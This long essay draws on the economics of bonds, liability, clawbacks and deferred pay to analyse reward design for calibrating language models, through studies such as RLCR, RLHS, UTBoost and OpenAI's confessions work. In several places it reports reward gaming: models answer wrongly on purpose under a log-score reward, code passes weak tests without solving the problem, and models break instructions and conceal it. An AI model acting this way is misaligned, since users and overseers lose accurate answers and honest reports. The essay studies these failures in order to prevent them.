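An agent in an economic model finds the best confidence threshold by comparing the payoffs of all the options. A language model reaches that threshold only if a long series of small training updates leads to it, and those updates depend on details that wouldn't affect the agent's choice.

RLEC's factor (1 − t)^b is one such detail, because it leaves the best policy unchanged at every stated threshold. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports very different results for different fixed values of b. At b = 1, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even without GRPO's division. At b = 0, its abstention rates differed between thresholds early on but swung sharply during training. At b = 0.5, the rates took about 400 steps to separate clearly.

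A trader who has never turned down a bet can start doing so on the day his contract changes, but training can only reward responses that the model samples. When Gao and colleagues used binary grading for all the questions in KARL's first stage, the model completely stopped abstaining. The second stage offered a full point for abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, but none of its sampled responses was an abstention, so it never received that reward. It finished with 44.5% of its answers wrong and no abstentions.

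## Bonding: making the model stake something on its answer

A model can't learn from a reward for abstaining if it never abstains during training. A developer can avoid this problem by having the model answer every question and state how sure it is, which determines how many points it puts at risk. In economics, a bond is a stake that an agent forfeits for bad conduct.

### Bonds for officials and workers

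Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a state could keep police officers and auditors from taking bribes. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, reduces their model to one equation. An official who is caught loses his job and goes back to the wage he could earn elsewhere. If the bribe is b and the state catches him with probability d, honesty pays once his wage is above that outside wage by at least

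b(1 − d)/d.

Suppose an official could earn $40,000 elsewhere, someone offers him a $5,000 bribe, and the state catches one bribe in five. The state has to pay him a premium of $20,000, which brings his wage to $60,000. If he takes the bribe, he has an 80% chance of getting $65,000 and a 20% chance of getting $40,000, which averages $60,000, the same as he earns by staying honest.

A premium that large makes the job worth paying for, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling it for $20,000. An honest official then earns no more overall than he would elsewhere. The fee acts as a bond because he loses what he paid for if the state dismisses him. As with fines, the state could audit less and charge more. If it caught only one bribe in ten, the fee would be $45,000. But Olken points out that a high fee gives the state a reason to dismiss honest officials and sell their jobs again.

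Olken also reviews a test of the theory by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who studied what hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Prices fell by about 15% at first and were still about 10% lower later, when monitoring was lighter. Purchasing officers who earned well above what they could earn elsewhere had more to lose, and they cut prices more than the others, but the difference was clear only after monitoring had eased. This fits the theory, in which a large stake adds little when the state is almost sure to catch a corrupt official anyway.

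*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) applied the same reasoning to private firms. If slacking off is worth $100 to a worker and his employer notices 5% of the time, a $2,000 bond is enough to deter him without the employer spending anything on monitoring. Yet firms do watch their workers. In 1983, about 7% of American workers in private firms outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, while up-front bonds were rare.

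One common explanation for why firms seldom require bonds is that workers don't have the cash. Dickens and colleagues doubt this, because firms could still take whatever cash a new worker has, and they seldom do. Another explanation is that an employer who holds a bond can keep it by falsely accusing the worker. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer can still threaten to make the worker forfeit the bond unless they accept lower pay. Dickens and colleagues accept that this limits the size of bonds but doubt that it matters for the typical employer. They find it more plausible that bonds are rare because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and because harsh punishments damage morale.

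A bond can also be built into a worker's pay. In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear argued that firms underpay workers early in their careers and overpay them later. Kevin Lang describes the low starting wages as a bond that the firm repays through higher wages later, unless it catches the worker shirking and fires him. *Workers' Trust Funds and Wage Profiles* (1989) shows that deferred pay is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted on the first day, because deferred pay takes time to build up and a new worker has little to lose without an upfront bond.

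### Stated confidence as a stake

A bond made of points avoids the problems of lack of cash and dishonest employers. A developer can give the model any number of points before each question, and gains nothing by taking them back unfairly.

A deposit of fixed size is equivalent to an error penalty. Giving the model 3 points before each question and taking them back after a wrong answer adds 3 to every score it would get under a 3-point penalty, so the threshold for answering stays the same. Bonding differs from a penalty only when the model chooses how much to stake.

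Damani and colleagues let it choose by stating its confidence. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Write q for the stated confidence and c for the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The first term is the usual binary score. The second subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result. The table shows what the model stakes at each level of confidence, and its average reward when its answer has a 50% chance of being right.

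| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Stating 0% stakes nothing, and each increase in confidence raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. For a model with correctness probability p, the average reward is

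p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the last term zero. Its average reward is then p², which is never negative, so it loses nothing on average by answering, but it gets less if it misstates its confidence. With a 25% chance of being right, it earns 0.06 on average if it says 25% and loses 0.36 if it says 90%. The reward also increases with p, so a model choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance should give the first.

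This reward combines the error penalties for every confidence threshold. Raising confidence slightly above q increases the reward in proportion to 1 − q if the answer is right and reduces it in proportion to q if the answer is wrong. The ratio of loss to gain is q/(1 − q), which is the error penalty for a threshold of q. At 75% confidence, for example, the model would in effect risk 3 points to gain 1 by going higher, so it should do so only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

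The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a threshold before training. Each user can ignore answers below her own threshold, so one model can serve people with different needs.

Grader mistakes also do less damage under RLCR than under a large fixed penalty. If a grader rejects some right answers, a large fixed penalty can stop a model from answering even when it is certain. Under RLCR, if the grader rejected 5% of right answers, that model would learn to report 95% confidence and keep answering. Accepting wrong answers is more serious. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has a 75% chance of being marked right, so the model would learn to report 75% confidence and mislead its users.

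A weakness of RLCR is that it rewards early progress on hard questions much less than binary grading does. Raising the chance of being right from zero to 10% adds 0.10 to the average score under binary grading, but only 0.01 under RLCR.

### Why the penalty has to be bounded

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another, the logarithmic score, adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. Under this rule too, reporting honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, but the rule can make a wrong answer more attractive than a right one.

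Suppose a right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence and log is the natural logarithm. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it earns log 1, which is 0. Whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose than by giving that answer with an honest confidence.

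The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a right answer given with low confidence. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer scores 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, while a wrong one scores −0.01. Damani and colleagues prove that a model always has reason to give its best answer only if the penalty for a right answer never exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. Under the Brier score, this difference in penalties is 1 − 2q, where q is the stated confidence. It is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. Under the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

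One experiment used a guessing game that draws one of five options, with odds unknown to the model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model saw up to five earlier draws and had to predict the next. It could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of zero. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to answer −1 nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect but it never predicted a draw correctly.

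The collapse doesn't always happen. When the researchers trained a model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, it still got 59.5% of the questions right. They think the risk of collapse depends on the questions and the size of the model.

RLCR can cap the loss for an error at 1 point, whatever harm the error does, without bringing back the problem of limited liability. The stake only has to make reporting its confidence honestly the model's best strategy. It doesn't have to match the harm, because the user allows for that when she decides how much confidence to require.

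The Brier score only weakly discourages overconfidence near certainty. If a model is right 99% of the time but says 99.9%, its users will expect a tenth as many errors as they get. This raises the model's average penalty by only about 0.00008 per answer under the Brier score, but by about 0.014 under the logarithmic score, more than 170 times as much. The Brier score, which is bounded, therefore gives the model very little reason to get these digits right, though they matter to a user who needs to be 99% sure, such as a doctor.

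### Results from training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA separately with each of several rewards. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can push stated probabilities to the extremes. The first row of the table is the binary-reward baseline, and the other tasks are the six the model wasn't trained on.

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
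|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR with logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On math problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where the calibration error was 0.21. That is an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is too large for a user to rely on a precise confidence threshold.

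Giving half credit for abstaining improved calibration much less. Under that reward, a model only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so it has no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%. The comparison is a little unfair to this reward, because the model had to answer every test question and then state its confidence, which it had not practiced.

RLCR also made stated confidence more informative. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% after binary training. The binary-trained model's word probabilities did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 72%, but worse on the other tasks, at 60% compared with 68% for stated confidence after RLCR.

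Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. Asking the binary-trained model to analyze its doubts before giving a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis, and it used fewer than half as many words.

Results with other models were mixed. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 (7B), but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. All these models are small, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest ones.

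### Training only the bet

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025) describe confidence as a bet. Their model answers a trivia question and then states its confidence from 0 to 10. A higher number earns more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. They use the logarithmic score, treating 0 as a probability of 0.001 and 10 as 0.999 to keep the loss finite. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

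On that scale, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns the full 1 point, the same as a right answer with full confidence. Stangel and colleagues noticed that a model could exploit this by always answering wrongly, so they add 0.25 for a right answer. That bonus looks too small. A model that is right half the time and states a confidence of 5 out of 10 would average about 0.80 from the bet and 0.125 from the bonus. The total, roughly 0.92, is less than the 1 point it could get by answering wrongly on purpose. If the bonus is on the same scale as the bet, a deliberate wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 70% chance of being right.

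The method's better safeguard is that the model writes its answer first, and training changes only how it chooses the number that follows. The reward never affects the answer, so the model can't gain by giving a worse one.

Stangel and colleagues report better calibration, including on tasks the model hadn't trained on. Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach with the Brier score, starting from the model they had trained with a binary reward. Accuracy fell to zero when they applied a calibration-only reward to the whole response. When they applied it only to the analysis of doubts and the stated confidence, accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. A developer could therefore add this kind of bet to a finished model without retraining its answers, although RLCR was better calibrated on HotpotQA and the other tasks.

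### Rewarding knowledge instead of gambling

Under RLCR, an honest model's average reward is p², where p is its chance of being right. This reward is convex, like the payoffs that led the trader and the indebted owner to gamble, but it doesn't create the same incentive. It is convex in the model's chance of being right, which the model can spread more widely only by learning something. The trader's bonus is convex in the outcome of his bets, and he can spread those outcomes more widely whenever he likes by betting more.

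Suppose a model has an answer with a 50% chance of being right and can check it. Half the time the check raises the chance to 90%, and half the time it lowers it to 10%. Without the check, the model reports 50% and earns 0.25 on average. With the check, it reports 90% or 10% and averages 0.81 or 0.01, which comes to 0.41 overall. If it skips the check and reports 90% or 10% at random, it averages only 0.09, so the reward encourages the model to check its answer rather than pretend that it has.

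Under every proper scoring rule, an honest model's average score is a convex function of p. For any fixed stated confidence, the average score plotted against p is a straight line. At each p, an honest model gets the score on the highest of these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

Under binary grading the curve is a straight line, because the average score is p. The check above would not raise the average score unless it led the model to a different answer, since the average of 90% and 10% is still 50%. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer gives some reward for checking. Without the check, the model's confidence is below the 75% threshold, so it abstains and earns 0. With the check, its confidence rises to 90% half the time, and answering then earns an average of 0.6. It abstains the other half of the time, so its overall average is 0.3. Such a penalty rewards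 only information that might move the model across its threshold, whereas RLCR rewards any information that changes p.

### Stakes that can run out

A bond deters an agent only while the agent still has something left to lose. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero. If b is the budget that remains, a result worth R therefore counts for the agent as

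the larger of −b and R.

Their example is an AI assistant talking to a person who ends the conversation when her accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has three possible responses, and the last column shows the value of each when one round remains and the budget is 10.

| Response | Possible results | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 |
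|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person, but the assistant chooses the extremely detailed one. The assistant can lose at most 10 points, so losses of 20 and 100 count the same for it, and the extremely detailed answer fails less often. That answer is worth 4.5 points more to the assistant than its true average, because the assistant has a 5% chance of escaping 90 points of loss. In the final round, the assistant would choose the moderate answer only with a budget above 50.

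This can reverse when many rounds remain, because an assistant that runs out of budget loses everything it could have earned in those rounds. It therefore has a reason to play safe while its budget is small. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that low budgets encourage risk when few rounds remain and caution when many do, while an agent with a large enough budget picks the response with the highest average reward.

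In their calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky response only when the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough estimate suggests why. Starting from a budget of 10, the assistant could ask 11 cautious questions to build up enough to survive a dissatisfied reaction. Each would earn 1 point instead of the usual 7, so it would give up 66 points in total. One detailed answer would get it almost as far in a single round, but with a 5% risk of losing the rest of the conversation. Caution is therefore better only if the rest of the conversation is worth more than about 1,240 points, or nearly 180 rounds at 7 points each.

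Raising the penalty doesn't help. If a very dissatisfied reaction carried a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to raise the reward for a safe alternative. Here a neutral reaction follows only from asking for more detail, so making that reaction worth more than 9 points would lead the assistant to ask. Credit for abstaining deters guessing in the same way. If every available response could lead to the disaster, no change in the rewards could guarantee that the assistant avoids it.

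This result is about agents that know all the probabilities, plan perfectly, and have a single resource that can run out. It doesn't cover how a model learns, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary training score, which has no budget to run out. It becomes relevant when a developer trains or instructs an agent to complete a long task that ends at the first serious failure.

### People and banks with little to lose

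Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he can't pay for the harm he does. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as a $30,000 loss. Suppose he can halve a 10% chance of such an accident by taking precautions that cost him the equivalent of $2,000. He ought to take them, since they prevent $5,000 of harm on average, but he won't because they save him only $1,500.

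In that example he was liable for any accident he caused. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take proper care. Spending $2,000 on precautions then frees him from liability, which saves him an expected $3,000 (10% of $30,000), so the precautions are worth taking. Shavell proves that a negligence rule can produce the right amount of care even when an injurer's assets are smaller than the harm he might do, although it too fails if he has almost nothing.

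A developer could copy the negligence rule by penalizing a wrong answer only if the model skipped a required step, such as looking up a source. This could deter carelessness with a smaller penalty, but the grader would have to examine how the model reached its answer, which an outcome reward doesn't measure.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would otherwise escape. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral person in his position never buys it.

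Banks also have their future profits at stake. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, call the value of these expected profits the bank's franchise value. A bank loses this value if a gamble fails and the regulator closes the bank. Suppose a gamble has an 80% chance of earning a bank an extra $10 million and a 20% chance of closing it. On average, the bank gains $8 million and loses a fifth of its franchise value, so it should refuse the gamble if that value is more than $40 million and accept if it is less.

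Competition lowers banks' future profits, which makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues cite Michael Keeley's 1990 finding that reforms that increased competition among American banks reduced their franchise value and led to more failures in the 1980s. Regulators can make banks put up more of their own capital, which works like a larger bond. But capital is expensive, so this requirement also reduces future profits, which offsets part of the benefit. Hellmann and colleagues therefore propose combining the requirement with a ceiling on the interest banks pay depositors, to protect those profits.

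Olken describes similar behavior among officials in an Indian employment program. When one way of stealing from the program was about to become more valuable, officials stole less in another way, as if they didn't want to risk losing their positions.

A model answering separate questions in training has no franchise value, because an error on one question doesn't affect its chances on the next. A developer could create some by scoring questions in runs, with 1 point for each right answer and an end to the run at the first wrong one. Write F for the points the model can still expect from the rest of the run. A right answer brings 1 + F, an abstention F and a wrong answer 0, so answering pays when p is above

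F/(1 + F).

This is the threshold for an error penalty of F. A model that expects to earn 3 more points (F = 3) should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. On the last question, F is zero, so any guess is worth making, just as the assistant takes its biggest risks in its final round.

### Real money behind a deployed agent

When a company deploys an AI agent for customers, the stake could be real money. The company might place $50,000 in escrow and forfeit it if the agent makes a costly mistake. But losing the company's money doesn't change the model's weights. The deposit affects the model's answers only through the company's decisions, including which model to use, how thoroughly to test it, which tasks to allow and whether to train it with a penalty for errors.

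The company could also tell the agent about the deposit, but that would help only to the extent that the agent responds to stakes described in its instructions. In Malenfant's experiments, this responsiveness varied widely between models.

Companies can be judgment-proof too. A startup with $2 million in assets will treat the risk of a $20 million error by its agent as a risk of losing $2 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two legal remedies for risky activities in general: requiring a minimum level of assets and requiring insurance. Both can make a company more careful about what it does and how, but they can also keep out poorer companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

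Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them otherwise. An insurer of AI agents might run its own tests and charge more for a model that often gives wrong answers with high confidence. If it had to charge every company the same premium, a company with full cover would save nothing by making its agent more careful.

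Someone also has to decide when the agent was wrong. A customer who receives the forfeited money has a reason to dispute correct answers, and a company that judges its own agent has a reason to deny errors. An employer who holds a worker's bond has the same kind of conflict of interest. Having a third party hold the deposit solves this problem only if that party can check the answers.

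## Clawbacks: taking reward back when an error comes to light

A stake protects the user only if somebody can tell, by the time the stake falls due, whether the answer was right. But some errors surface months or years after the agent has collected the reward. Banks and listed companies have the same problem with bonuses, and regulators have written detailed rules for it.

### Deferring, cancelling and recovering a bonus

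An employer can defer part of a bonus for years. If bad news arrives in the meantime, the employer can cancel the deferred part, a step British regulators call malus. A clawback recovers money the employee already has. The Bank of England's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), warns that people often confuse the two.

The difference matters because it is easier to withhold money than to recover it. John Stumpf, the head of the American bank Wells Fargo, gave up more than $40 million when he retired in 2016 after a scandal over fake accounts, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016). This was stock he had not yet received, so the bank could cancel it. In April 2017 the bank's board also clawed back about $28 million it had already paid him.

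British banks have to use all three methods for "material risk takers", the employees whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. Under the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook, a bank must defer at least 40% of such an employee's bonus for at least four years, and 60% of any part above £660,000. Someone awarded £1 million can therefore receive £532,000 at the start and £117,000 in each of the next four years. There are exemptions for small banks, and for employees who earn no more than £660,000 in total and get no more than a third of it from bonuses.

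The bank should reduce the unpaid part if there is reasonable evidence of misbehavior or material error, if risk management fails badly, or if the business has a serious downturn. It must also make all reasonable efforts, for at least seven years after the award, to recover money already paid in cases of misbehavior, error or failed risk management. It can extend this period to ten years for senior managers if an investigation is under way.

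Until October 2025, some senior managers had to wait seven years for their deferred pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut this to four, partly because the regulator had found that banks discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision. But fewer than half had emerged within three years, and by then most of the deferred money may have been paid out. After three and a half years, the employee with the £1 million bonus would have only one instalment still unpaid, less than 12% of the total, and the bank would have to claw back the rest.

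The main American rule, Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), doesn't require deferral. It applies when a listed company has to correct its published accounts. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains, the company must recover any excess incentive pay that executives received in the previous three financial years, even if they did nothing wrong. If an executive received a $1 million bonus but would have received $700,000 based on the corrected profits, he owes $300,000. Companies had to adopt such policies by December 1, 2023. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal from November, would change what companies disclose about clawbacks but doesn't list Rule 10D-1 among the rules it would amend.

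### Why full repayment is not enough

The executive in this example repays only the $300,000 he should never have received. If he risks nothing else, overstating profits leaves him no worse off when the company is certain to find out, and better off on average when it might not.

The same is true of a model. Suppose it earns 1 point as soon as it gives an answer, and a later check catches each wrong answer with probability d. If the developer takes back only the point, a caught error scores 0 and a missed one keeps its 1. With p as the chance that the answer is right, answering earns an average of

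p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d.

This average is never negative, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, which earns 0. If the check catches every error and the clawback takes back only the reward, the average is p, the same as under binary grading, except that the correction comes later.

If the developer also deducts L points for each error it catches, the average score becomes 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L), the formula for a grader that misses some errors. The table gives average scores for a guess with a 25% chance of being right.

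| What happens to a caught error | Half of errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model loses the 1 point it gained | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| The model also loses 3 more points | −0.50 | −2.00 |

A clawback deters guessing only if it takes more than the answer earned. In business, an executive who misstates profits may lose his job or face prosecution as well as having his pay clawed back. British banks can also impose an extra loss through pay. The Bank of England says they may reduce any bonus still available, even one for a different year, so a banker can lose more than he gained from a bad decision.

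Both countries also try to stop employees from passing the loss to someone else. American companies may not compensate executives for a clawback, according to the rule's text as reproduced by the accounting firm PwC. British banks must make staff promise not to hedge or insure against pay cuts. These bans answer only part of Foster and Young's objection to clawbacks, because an investor who can't see a manager's positions still can't tell skill from a hidden gamble.

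### What happened at companies with clawbacks

By 2013, long before Rule 10D-1 took effect, about 60% of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had clawback provisions, but they rarely used them. American companies restated their accounts 6,736 times between 2004 and 2019, about 500 times because of alleged misconduct. Only 15 restatements could be linked to a clawback that the company itself had started. Although many of the companies had no clawback policy and many restatements correct innocent mistakes, this record would have given executives little reason to expect a clawback.

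Clawbacks nonetheless seem to have made companies more cautious. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that share prices fluctuated less at companies with clawbacks, and attributed this partly to more conservative investment and financing. The same pattern could appear if companies adopted clawbacks because they were already becoming more careful. The researchers therefore used three statistical methods, including matching companies with clawbacks to similar companies without them, and all three linked clawbacks to smaller fluctuations.

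Zhang's *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior* studied 228 financial firms between 2007 and 2012 and similarly found that returns became less volatile after firms adopted clawbacks, mainly at banks and brokers. This evidence is weaker because the period includes the financial crisis, after which risk would have fallen at many firms anyway.

Clawbacks can make people too cautious. An executive who fears one may turn down a risky project that is worth more than it costs, just as a model penalized too heavily for wrong answers withholds answers its users would want.

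The effect on misreporting is harder to measure. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. But a restatement also triggers the clawback, so executives have a new reason not to admit that the accounts are wrong. They can also reach a profit target without misstating anything, by cutting research spending. There is some evidence that companies with clawbacks did this. If so, executives replaced some misreporting with a kind of manipulation that clawbacks don't cover.

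Clawbacks and deferral can also shift pay from bonuses to salary. An employee who may lose part of a bonus has reason to ask for more fixed salary instead, which these rules don't cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects its shorter deferral period to encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary. This forecast implies that the longer period had pushed pay toward salary.

### How long to wait

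If waiting reveals more about an employee's work, an employer has a reason to delay pay, but employees value future money less than employers do. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) worked out the best compromise in *Only Time Will Tell*.

In this model, the agent acts once, either carefully or carelessly, and evidence about the choice arrives over time. The agent is impatient, and the contract can't charge him. If he is also risk-neutral, the best contract pays him only after the record of evidence that most strongly suggests he was careful.

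A loan officer is a good example. Suppose a carefully chosen loan has a 5% yearly rate of default and a carelessly chosen one has a 25% rate. The strongest evidence of care is then a loan that hasn't defaulted. After t years, this evidence has a strength of

I(t) = 1 − (chance that a careless loan survives)/(chance that a careful loan survives) = 1 − e^(−0.2t).

The strength starts at 0 and approaches 1. After one year it is only 0.18, because 78% of careless loans have survived too. After five and a half years it is 0.67, because about 76% of careful loans have survived but only 25% of careless ones.

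If care costs the officer $10,000 in effort, the bonus has to be worth $10,000/I(t) to him when he makes the loan. Suppose he also discounts future money by 10 percentage points a year more than the bank does. The bank's average cost is then e^(0.1t) times the bonus's value to him.

| Year of payment | Value of the bonus to the officer | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55,000 | $61,000 |
| 5.5 | $15,000 | $26,000 |
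| 10 | $12,000 | $31,000 |

Paying early is expensive because a careless officer would often get the bonus too, so the bonus has to be large to make care worthwhile. Paying very late is expensive because the officer discounts the bonus heavily. The 2019 working-paper version shows that the bank should wait until the growth rate of the evidence has fallen to the difference between the two discount rates, which happens here after about five and a half years. If the difference were 20 percentage points, the bank should pay after three and a half years.

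This assumes that the officer has no better job to go to. If he does, the bank has to offer him a certain value anyway, so stronger evidence no longer lets it pay him less. It should then delay the bonus only long enough to make care worthwhile, and in some cases it should split the bonus between an early date and a late one.

A model doesn't benefit from getting points earlier, so deferral doesn't have the drawback that limits it for the loan officer. But the developer still has a reason not to wait for all the evidence, because training can't use a score that doesn't exist yet.

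### A weight update can't be handed back

An executive can repay $300,000 and leave everyone's accounts as if he had never received it. A developer can't take a reward back from a model this way, because the reward has already changed the model's weights and later training has built on that change. The developer could restore a copy saved before the reward and repeat the training from there, but this would discard everything the model had learned since.

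The practical substitute is to give the same answer a negative reward later. The developer has to store the question and the exact answer so that the penalty applies to the behavior that earned the reward. A general penalty months later would discourage whatever the model was doing at the time.

Even a correctly aimed penalty may not cancel the original reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward pushes an answer in proportion to 1 minus the answer's current probability. If the model gave the answer 20% of the time when it earned the point, the push was 0.8. If further training has since raised the probability to 60%, taking a point away gives a push of only 0.4 in the other direction, so the developer would have to deduct two points to cancel the original reward.

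Under GRPO, a grading mistake also affects the other answers in the group, so a full correction has to rescore all of them. Suppose the grader accepted three of eight answers and one of the three later proves wrong. The average score should have been 2/8 instead of 3/8. The false answer was 5/8 above the average when it should have been 2/8 below, and each of the other seven should have been 1/8 higher relative to the average.

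It is simpler to defer the reward by leaving an answer out of training until the developer knows whether it was right, because then there is nothing to undo.

### Rewards given with hindsight

Developers can sometimes get the benefit of waiting by simulating the outcome instead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a camera that works underwater, and the assistant recommends one without knowing whether it does. The shopper is pleased with the confident answer and would rate it highly at the time, but she would not do so a week later, after water had ruined the camera.

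In RLHS, a language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The researchers used it to train assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses, with another language model playing the customer. Training on immediate ratings raised the shopping assistant's ratings but made its advice less useful. Training on hindsight ratings improved the advice, and human participants who tried the resulting assistant regretted fewer of their purchases.

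The method is limited by the information available to the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the model in training simulates the outcomes, because the evaluator no longer has to rely on predictions that the assistant's own words have influenced. But if the simulator has no information that the camera leaks, it can't show the shopper a ruined one. The method can therefore reveal the consequences only of errors that somebody could already have found.

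In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events. The model stated a probability for each event, and its reward depended on what had happened. They used about 110,000 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and about 100,000 of these questions were computer-generated. They tried GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, but trained the final model with a related algorithm, ReMax.

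Averaging seven forecasts per question gave the model a mean squared error of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. That made it about as accurate as o1, a much larger OpenAI model, and it was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.042. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a model to state honest probabilities about things nobody could have checked at the time, if the scoring rule is proper.

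Using past events avoids the wait, but the model must not already know what happened. The events have to be more recent than its pretraining text, and any news articles it receives must predate the outcome. Otherwise, training rewards it for remembering. The supply of suitable questions also shrinks each time a developer starts from a newer base model.

### Regrading and confession

Sometimes an error comes to light late because the grader missed it. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests for the software benchmark SWE-bench and found 345 pieces of code that had passed the original tests without solving the problem. Correcting the scores affected 40.9% of leaderboard entries for one version of the benchmark, changing 18 rankings, and 24.4% for another, changing 11.

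This is a clawback of leaderboard points, and it has the same weakness as Rule 10D-1. A false pass drops from 1 to 0, the same score as submitting nothing, so a developer still loses nothing when its model submits doubtful code. The correction also leaves the models unchanged. A model trained with the original tests as its reward would have learned to write code that passes them, and better tests would help only if the developer trained with them.

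A developer might find more errors by asking the model to report them. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After GPT-5 Thinking had answered, they asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A grader rewarded this confession only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the reward for the original answer.

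Without this separation, training would favor concealing errors, much as a clawback triggered by financial restatements gives executives a reason not to restate. Suppose a wrong answer has slipped past the grader and earned 1 point, and an honest confession earns half a point. If the model keeps the original point, confessing brings its total to 1.5. If it lost that point by confessing, it would end with 0.5, compared with at least 1 for keeping quiet.

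In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. It often confessed even before the special training, which improved its honesty only modestly. A model can admit only what it recognizes, so this method should work better for deliberate shortcuts and known guesses than for confident false beliefs.

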